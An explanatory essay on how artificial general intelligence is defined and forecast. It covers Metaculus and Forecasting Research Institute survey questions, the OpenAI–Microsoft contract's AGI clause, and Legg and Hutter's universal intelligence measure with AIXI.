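Other critics think the tests are too easy. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting AGI*, a summary of an essay on such forecasts, warns that a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace human workers because it could not act on its own for long enough. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* suggests that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself might satisfy even the harder list. The market's few traders put the chance at 76% that its author would find the list too weak.

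A checklist can be too hard, because an AI that can run a company's accounts might fail it for never having played an Atari game. The same checklist can also be too easy, because an AI that passes all four tests might lose track of the accounts after an hour.

Users have also wondered how many forecasters read the criteria and how many just picture "AGI" and choose a date. The median would then combine forecasts of different events. News reports make the problem worse. In 2023, for example, the Lifeboat Foundation reposted a headline that presented a forecast about four tests as "human-like AI by 2026".

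### Every cognitive task by April 2028

Another Metaculus question, *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence*, uses the language of the researcher surveys to ask when machines will be able to "accomplish every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". In July 2026 the estimate was 11 April 2028. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 put HLMI in 2042.

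The wording is nearly the same except for "cognitive", which leaves out physical tasks and so could bring the date forward. The forecasters also differ. AI Impacts surveys published researchers, while Metaculus users volunteer, and those who expect rapid progress may be keener to forecast it. The Metaculus estimate is also 19 months newer. AI Impacts averages its respondents' probability curves, half of which are based on the question format that produces later dates. Measuring how much of the 14-year difference comes from the word "cognitive" would require asking the same people both versions.

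Metaculus' figures from July 2026 give another reason not to attribute the difference to wording. Machines that did every cognitive task better than people should have little trouble with a school exam, ambiguous pronouns or an old video game, so weakly general AI ought to come first. But its median was August 2028, four months after the date for the question about every cognitive task. The rule about a unified system and the wait for someone to run the tests could explain some of this. Or the people who answered the cognitive question may expect faster progress than those who answered the other one. If so, they would probably also have given the AI Impacts question an earlier date than the researchers did.

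## AGI as what an expert panel will agree exists

The Forecasting Research Institute has designated people to judge whether AGI has arrived, whereas Metaculus relies on lists of tests. The Institute relied on a single philosopher in 2022 and on a majority of its own panel in 2026.

### Nick Bostrom as the judge

In its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the Institute asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers.

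| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A human judge can assess a kind of system that nobody foresaw in 2022. But the outcome then depends on Bostrom's standards, which he could raise or lower at any time. He was born in 1973, so if the question is still open in 2100, someone else will almost certainly have to judge it.

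The tournament also asked when one system would pass a list of tests much like those on Metaculus, and the superforecasters' median was 2060. If their probability that Bostrom will say AGI exists rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures in the table, it reaches 50% in about 2077. They apparently expected him to require more than good test results.

In the follow-up survey, from November 2022 to February 2023, the Institute dropped Bostrom as judge and defined AGI more loosely, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. On the earlier Bostrom question, those who also took the follow-up survey had given a 21% chance by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100, which suggests about 43% by 2070.

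The clause about a profound transformation widens the event, which should have raised the survey's figure, but "cheap" and "fully" narrow the event. Bostrom might accept a system that thinks as well as people but is very expensive to run, while the survey definition would exclude it. The respondents also differed, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey question and only about 30 answered the one about Bostrom. The tournament rewarded accuracy and had people argue in teams, and the survey did neither. ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because it should have made people expect AGI sooner.

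The survey answers also did not fit together well. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain such differences, so some people were evidently more willing to agree that AGI will arise than to give it a probability of at least 50%.

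The tournament could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued for measures of this kind on topics that are hard to score objectively. On the AGI question, a forecaster who wanted the reward had to predict other people's predictions of Bostrom's opinion. In practice, most of them seem to have thought about AI and ignored Bostrom. The main arguments that Hadshar collects from the teams concern recent progress, shortages of training data, wars and the need for new breakthroughs, but not Bostrom's standards.

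### The definition of 2026

In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey every month until 2028. The panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly all the early forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

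In the survey of April–May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee" in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a person performs.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the system succeed in every occupation. It may fail a tenth of the tasks within each one, but a system that outperforms nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants and only half of all interpreters does not qualify.

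The definition uses people's performance in 2025 as its standard. Without that date, the standard would rise as professionals used AI to improve their work, and AI might never match people who were using it.

The phrase "commercially available" adds a small deployment requirement to what is otherwise a definition of capability. A system that a company keeps for its own research does not count, however good it is. The company has to offer it for sale, but the definition does not require any sales. Few people might buy a system priced at the top of the permitted range, so AGI in this sense could exist for some time with little effect on employment.

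The Forecasting Research Institute gives a second version in a footnote to its post on the results, where the system must beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is harder in that the best translator in the world is far better than one at the 90th percentile, but easier in that a system could do the vast majority of all tasks and still be useless in several occupations. Anyone quoting the survey's dates should use the fuller definition, which the Institute says it gave respondents.

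### An 80% chance, and 2050 if it happens

The Institute asked about the panel's agreement rather than about when such a system would exist. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. If the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

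The experts' 2050 is earlier than their 50% year, because it leaves out every future in which the panel does not agree before 2100. Multiplying puts those futures back in:

P(agreement by year t) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
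| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall 50% year is about 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be seven or eight years too early.

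The difference is larger for people with more doubts. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance that the panel will ever agree, but expects it to do so by about 2040 if it does. Her answer to the second question moves the median year earlier, even though she thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century.

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. They now give about a 40% chance that the panel will do so by 2047. The experts' estimate fell from 45.5% by 2050 to about 40% by 2047. That small drop means little, because the judge and the definition both changed and at most 15 experts answered in 2022. The superforecasters' estimate nearly doubled, so many of them have probably changed their minds.

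When the same survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, close to the forecast for December. If the experts are as cautious about AGI, 2050 may be too late, although a quick gain on software tasks is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do the jobs that are hardest to automate.

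### Forecasting an opinion

An expert panel can consider abilities that no test measures. Panelists may notice, for example, that a system with perfect exam marks loses track of a legal case after two days. They can also ignore a test that has become obsolete, and nobody has to organise a contest before they can make a judgement.

In return, respondents have to forecast an opinion. Let p be the probability that a system meeting the definition exists by some year. Let h be the probability that a majority agrees if it does exist, and f the probability that a majority agrees although it does not. A consistent respondent then answers:

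p × h + (1 − p) × f

Someone with p = 30%, h = 90% and f = 20% should answer 27% + 14% = 41%. Someone who thinks AGI is far more likely but expects the panel to be more reluctant to agree that it exists, with p = 70%, h = 60% and f = 0, should answer 42%. Their answers are nearly identical, although the second person thinks AGI is more than twice as likely.

Experts disagree even about what AI can do today. In 2025 some respondents thought the Institute's description of slow progress up to 2030 had already come true, while one critic thought it described something close to AGI. Under a majority rule, AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half the panel is persuaded, and by then a third may have been convinced for years. A respondent who expects such a delay should give a later year for the panel's agreement than for AGI itself.

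Respondents also have to guess who will be on the panel. The Institute has planned its monthly surveys only until 2028, and the experts' median year is more than two decades after that. By 2050 most of the panelists would be different people, and they might take for granted abilities that would astonish today's members.

### Described worlds in place of a label

The Institute has also asked about general progress in AI without using the word "AGI". In 2025 it described three worlds at the end of 2030, and respondents compared the future they expected with the descriptions:

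- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
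- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days and writes books of Pulitzer Prize standard, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person, which is stricter on cost than LEAP's definition of AGI.

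A respondent doesn't need a view on what "general" means to answer such a question. But each world combines abilities that could arrive decades apart. If AI speeds up research enormously while robots still can't handle dishes reliably, none of the three worlds fits, and the Institute tells respondents to pick the best match on balance.

In LEAP's first survey, the Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each world as the best match at the end of 2030. Their average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute's report presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, and contrasted it with the forecasts of company leaders who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

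Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that everyone would recognise it if it happened, should answer 23%. So should a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

They also objected to the choice of worlds. Because the question asks for the best match, a world in which AI hardly improved after 2025 would count as "slow". One critic thought even the slow world required a lot of progress, and worried that offering it as the lowest option would make respondents expect more. One of the report's authors replied that the panelists understood what "best matching" meant and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. No version of the question included a lower option, so the results can't show whether the options influenced anyone.

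The Institute accepted the point about probabilities and corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will find the rapid world the closest match. The correction does not fix the survey answers, since some respondents may have made the same mistake as the original report. At least one forecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question.

The Institute asks the indirect question because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score every forecast, whereas people may still disagree about which world came true. That is a good reason to ask it, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct question, and one critic suggested asking both.

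In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for their own probabilities that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%.

Respondents then forecast the American economy in each scenario. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with the median forecast of 2.5% overall in every group. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%. Growth of 3.5% is far below the 15% that the Institute once used to define transformative AI, so an economist could be sure that AI will outdo people at most tasks and still think a transformation by that definition very unlikely.

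Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A question about the date of AGI can't reveal disagreement about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also uses scenarios of AI progress, in its case to estimate how much rapid progress would add to the risk.

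Another LEAP question compares AI with past technologies, on a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. In spring 2026 experts gave on average a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank a level higher, with the rise of humans. Together these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as farming, compared with about 20% in the table above for the panel agreeing by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that many experts share Karnofsky's view that AI could transform society without first matching people at everything. When the Institute measured transformation by economic growth in 2022–23, the order was reversed, with AGI ahead of transformation.

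## Artificial general intelligence as a company goal and a contract term

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a contract that gave Microsoft, its partner and investor, rights that would end when OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies therefore needed a definition of AGI and someone to decide whether it had been met. That decision could have been worth billions of dollars to them, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists neither gain nor lose money by agreeing that AGI exists.

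### From a research aim to a company goal

Mark Gubrud gave the earliest known definition of AGI in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security, which METR quotes. He described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable almost anywhere that industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. His definition was partly cognitive and partly functional.

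jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, credits the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining it in 2002. Gubrud's paper is five years older, but Goertzel and Legg did make the term popular. Goertzel wanted a title for a book, and a name that would bring together researchers with the same aim and separate their work from narrow AI. He loosely defined AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. This is a cognitive definition, and it mentions neither jobs nor human performance. It was enough to tell researchers whether they shared a goal, but it would be hard to forecast a date for it.

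Goertzel later organised the first conference on AGI. In 2011 Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called AGI "the emerging term of art" for "real" AI. A year later, Müller and Bostrom avoided the term in their poll. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI.

### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

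OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the organization to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that only help people work faster, much as "unaided" does in the AI Impacts surveys. The charter doesn't specify how much supervision a system can have and still qualify, for example whether it could ask a manager for a decision once a day.

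The charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialist programs, one for each occupation, could qualify. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft instead refers to "a highly autonomous system", which, taken literally, would exclude such a collection.

"Outperform humans" is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which only required a machine to do as well as a typical human. But OpenAI does not specify which humans it means, or whether outperforming a translator means translating better, faster or more cheaply.

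The word "most" in "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous, as usual. The phrase is not limited to desk work, so AGI may need capable robots. It is unclear whether the phrase includes raising children, which is economically valuable even though parents do it unpaid.

OpenAI also sets no date for the list of work, whereas Karnofsky used the jobs of 2016. If machines took over bookkeeping and its price fell to almost nothing, bookkeeping would make up a smaller share of spending, and the work that humans still do better would make up a larger one. Machines could therefore take over one occupation after another for years without outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work, if work is weighted by spending at the time.

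The charter sets no limit on cost and doesn't specify who decides whether a system meets the definition. It also leaves open whether the systems must be doing the work or only be able to do it.

The definition is functional, but the word "intelligence" suggests something cognitive, and the press read it that way from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the charter's wording and explained that OpenAI wanted "to make machines smarter than people".

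OpenAI has also described AGI in terms of cognitive ability. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, it described a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Such a system might be unable to cook, nurse or mend a roof, and so fail the charter's definition if most valuable work is physical. Machines that drove lorries, served customers and kept accounts slightly better than people might meet it without mastering any field of study.

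One of the charter's promises depends on a forecast of AGI. If another project that shares OpenAI's concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", meaning the project's 50% year for AGI is at most two years away. Someone whose definition of AGI covers only desk work would probably think the trigger had been reached earlier than someone whose definition includes physical work.

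### The board decides

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Their 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the charter's definition, changing only "systems" to "a system".

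Someone had to decide when a system met this definition, and OpenAI gave the job to its own nonprofit board, which then had six members. Once the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, the system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", in the words of OpenAI that VentureBeat quotes. (IP is intellectual property, here the models and the methods behind them.)

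This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it would then keep its most valuable technology for itself. The definition was loose enough for the board to defend a wide range of dates. Microsoft had the opposite interest. But OpenAI also had reasons to wait, since it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a doubtful declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit. The essay on jasmi.news adds that any company that declared AGI would face intense scrutiny and a backlash.

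### About $100 billion in profits

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

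There was a maximum because OpenAI had capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and anything above it would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The threshold was therefore the point at which OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay these investors the maximum. Microsoft's share would have been large. In planning documents from early 2023, it targeted a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

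The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion as an addition to wording much like the charter's, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. News reports often presented the figure alone as the definition. The $100 billion could also build up over many years, so the comparison on jasmi.news with the yearly profits of Apple and the oil company Saudi Aramco makes it look harder to reach than it was.

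The systems needed only "the ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have claimed AGI before earning them. Someone would then have had to predict a product's future sales, which is not much easier than judging whether the product outperforms people. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029.

Profit is also a poor measure of what a machine can do. If three companies built equally capable systems, competition could push prices down until none earned $100 billion, even if the systems did most of the world's work. A company with little competition might earn that much from a chatbot that could not replace most workers. The charter's wording would have excluded the chatbot, but the three capable systems would still have failed the reported profit test.

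The threshold reduced Microsoft's risk of losing its rights before OpenAI could repay it. To gain from declaring AGI, OpenAI now had to build something it could sell at a large profit, not just a system that seemed clever enough. A system that it gave away for the public good would not have brought it closer to the threshold.

### An independent expert panel

OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement on the same day. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The verdict would have several effects:

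- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would no longer be the only one to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share at roughly 20%.
- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

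Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. It therefore had less to lose from a declaration of AGI than under the earlier terms, under which AGI would have ended its access. Microsoft also held about 27% of the new corporation, so its stake would entitle it to about $27 of every $100 that OpenAI no longer had to pay it.

OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early, but it could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. The panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI had made, so if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it, Microsoft would continue to receive its payments.

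Neither company published the panel's membership or the definition it would apply, and Transformer noted that its workings were unclear. If the panel had used the charter's wording, each side would have wanted experts who read "most" and "outperform" in its favour. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already said in February 2025 that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10%, a much higher standard than the charter's. That standard would have protected Microsoft's rights for much longer, although nobody has reported that he proposed it for the contract. The Decoder reports that he also doubted whether companies should declare their own AGI milestones.

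### Fixed dates in April 2026

OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later the companies amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

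The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, and reports that the technology site The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right, because Microsoft has already given up its exclusive rights and the payments now have an end date. But neither company has said what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods, which was due to end with the panel's verdict or in 2030, so the panel could still have a role there.

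| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's licence, which covered only earlier technology |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | Similar wording, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not reported | Microsoft's access to new technology |
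| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, revenue share and access to research |
| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Possibly access to research |

OpenAI said the new terms provide certainty and predictability. A company can plan around 2030 or 2032, but not around an event whose date its partner has a financial reason to dispute. The new terms also remove most of OpenAI's reward for declaring AGI, because its payments to Microsoft would stay the same.

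AGI remains OpenAI's official goal, and the mission in its *Our structure* is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a set of principles with a different emphasis. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they gave less weight to AGI and more to present concerns than the company's charter had.

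### Developers who avoid the word

Dario Amodei, who leads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". According to jasmi.news, he finds "AGI" too "religious" and too close to science fiction. Karnofsky introduced PASTA for a similar reason, to discuss the effects of AI without the baggage of the AGI debate. "Powerful AI" avoids these associations but is even vaguer than "AGI" unless it is defined. "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" specifies the type of work and the level of skill. A machine could reach that level without being able to do most jobs.

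Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he entered an agreement in which large payments depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, and will not try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. An automated researcher is a more specific goal than AGI, but if OpenAI defines it only once it arrives, nobody can check a forecast of it against a standard set in advance.

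The essay on jasmi.news argues that definitions of AGI have drifted over the decades towards what is practical, measurable and achievable. Some critics suspect that companies are lowering the standard to hide slowing progress. Altman, for example, later described AGI as tackling increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", which is weaker than the charter's requirement that machines outperform people at most valuable work. But the drift towards practical definitions is less clear than the essay suggests, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already required usefulness in industry and war.

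## Universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's formula

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparing machines with people, as most surveys do. Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term "AGI", worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that does not mention people. They wanted one scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses it as an equation.

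Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score that does not depend on what other agents can do. IQ would not have worked, because it only places a person within a population, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. The population of machines also changes with every new model, so a machine's IQ would fall whenever someone built a better one.

### From some 70 definitions to one sentence

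According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), Legg and Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They began with ten from psychologists that seemed to share a point of view. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote of "adapting oneself to circumstances". Another psychologist wrote of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and a third wrote of skill in achieving whatever one wants in life.

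These definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment. To "profit" or succeed, the individual must have a goal, which can be anything. The emphasis on learning implies that the environment contains surprises. Legg and Hutter put this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Other definitions list mental abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, names reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so an agent that succeeded using abilities humans lack would be just as intelligent.

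Legg and Hutter's definition fits less well with definitions based on the capacity to gain new abilities, under which a young child might be more intelligent than an adult who knows far more. Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is about how much time an agent should have to learn a task. François Chollet later based a rival definition on efficient learning.

### Agents, environments and rewards

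In the mathematical version, an agent π and an environment μ take turns. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The agent could be a program, a person pressing buttons or anything else that carries out the agent's rule.

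Legg and Hutter specify an agent's goal only through reward. Dog trainers do the same when they give treats for the right behaviour, because they cannot explain the goal to the dog. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. An environment for chess would reward the agent for winning.

In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round while a player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

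Comparing agents requires adding up their rewards over time, and the ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

A common solution is to give later rewards less weight, but this requires choosing a discount rate. An agent that discounts rewards by 5% a round effectively plans about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards matter.

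V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. If the coin game gave a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the rewards would add up to 1. An agent that always guessed "one" would have V = 0.5.

### Weighting environments by their complexity

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. As far as physicists know, these include the real universe. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average.

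Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already use this principle. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. On a test, 58 counts as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

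An agent that prefers simple explanations will sometimes fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note if the answer is "Yes" and keeps it if the answer is "No". By the 13th note an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter therefore average performance over many environments, so that sensible choices score well overall even if they sometimes end badly.

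Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long, irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

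The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V expresses the agent's success at achieving goals, the sum covers the wide range of environments, and the weights apply Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter's formula weights each environment only by the length of its shortest description, not by how hard it is to succeed in. A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a very intricate world that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing would perform perfectly there.

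### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and giving each the weight 2^(−K). As observations come in, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the others. It then works through every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

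AIXI scores highest because it maximises the weighted sum that the formula calculates. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same weights. AIXI's top score is weak evidence that the formula captures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed around AIXI.

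Better evidence comes from simple agents, which the formula ranks sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. An agent scores higher if it records which action has earned the most after each observation, higher still if it remembers the last two rounds, and higher again if it also plans two rounds ahead. Planning ahead helps, for instance, on a playground slide where climbing earns nothing but sliding down earns more than resting at the bottom.

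The chess computer Deep Blue scores below even the simplest of these learning agents because it excels only at chess, an environment with a tiny weight, and is useless in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They thought people might score no higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists still use it as an ideal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a related agent that predicts its future rewards without first working out which environment it is in.

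### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with K = 2, 3 and 5. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A but only 0.1 in B and C, and a generalist earns 0.7 in all three. The specialist's score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.266. The generalist's is 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125) = 0.284, so the generalist is slightly more intelligent by this measure.

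The length of a program depends on the language it uses, however. To calculate K, one has to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would have short programs for environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules. Suppose that on another machine the program for A is one bit shorter and the program for B one bit longer:

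| Reference machine | K for A, B and C | Weights | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 5 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.03125 | 0.266 | 0.284 |
| Second | 1, 4, 5 | 0.5, 0.0625, 0.03125 | 0.509 | 0.416 |

The specialist is now clearly ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but thought it was limited. A translation program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so switching machines can't change K by more than that length. For reasonable machines, the translation program should be short. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a change of ten bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. In the example, a change of one bit was enough to reverse the order.

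### Bad reference machines

Leike and Hutter (2015) show how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any fixed behaviour that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives about half of all the weight to one environment. This environment seems normal as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, but once the agent departs from it, the agent never gets any reward again.

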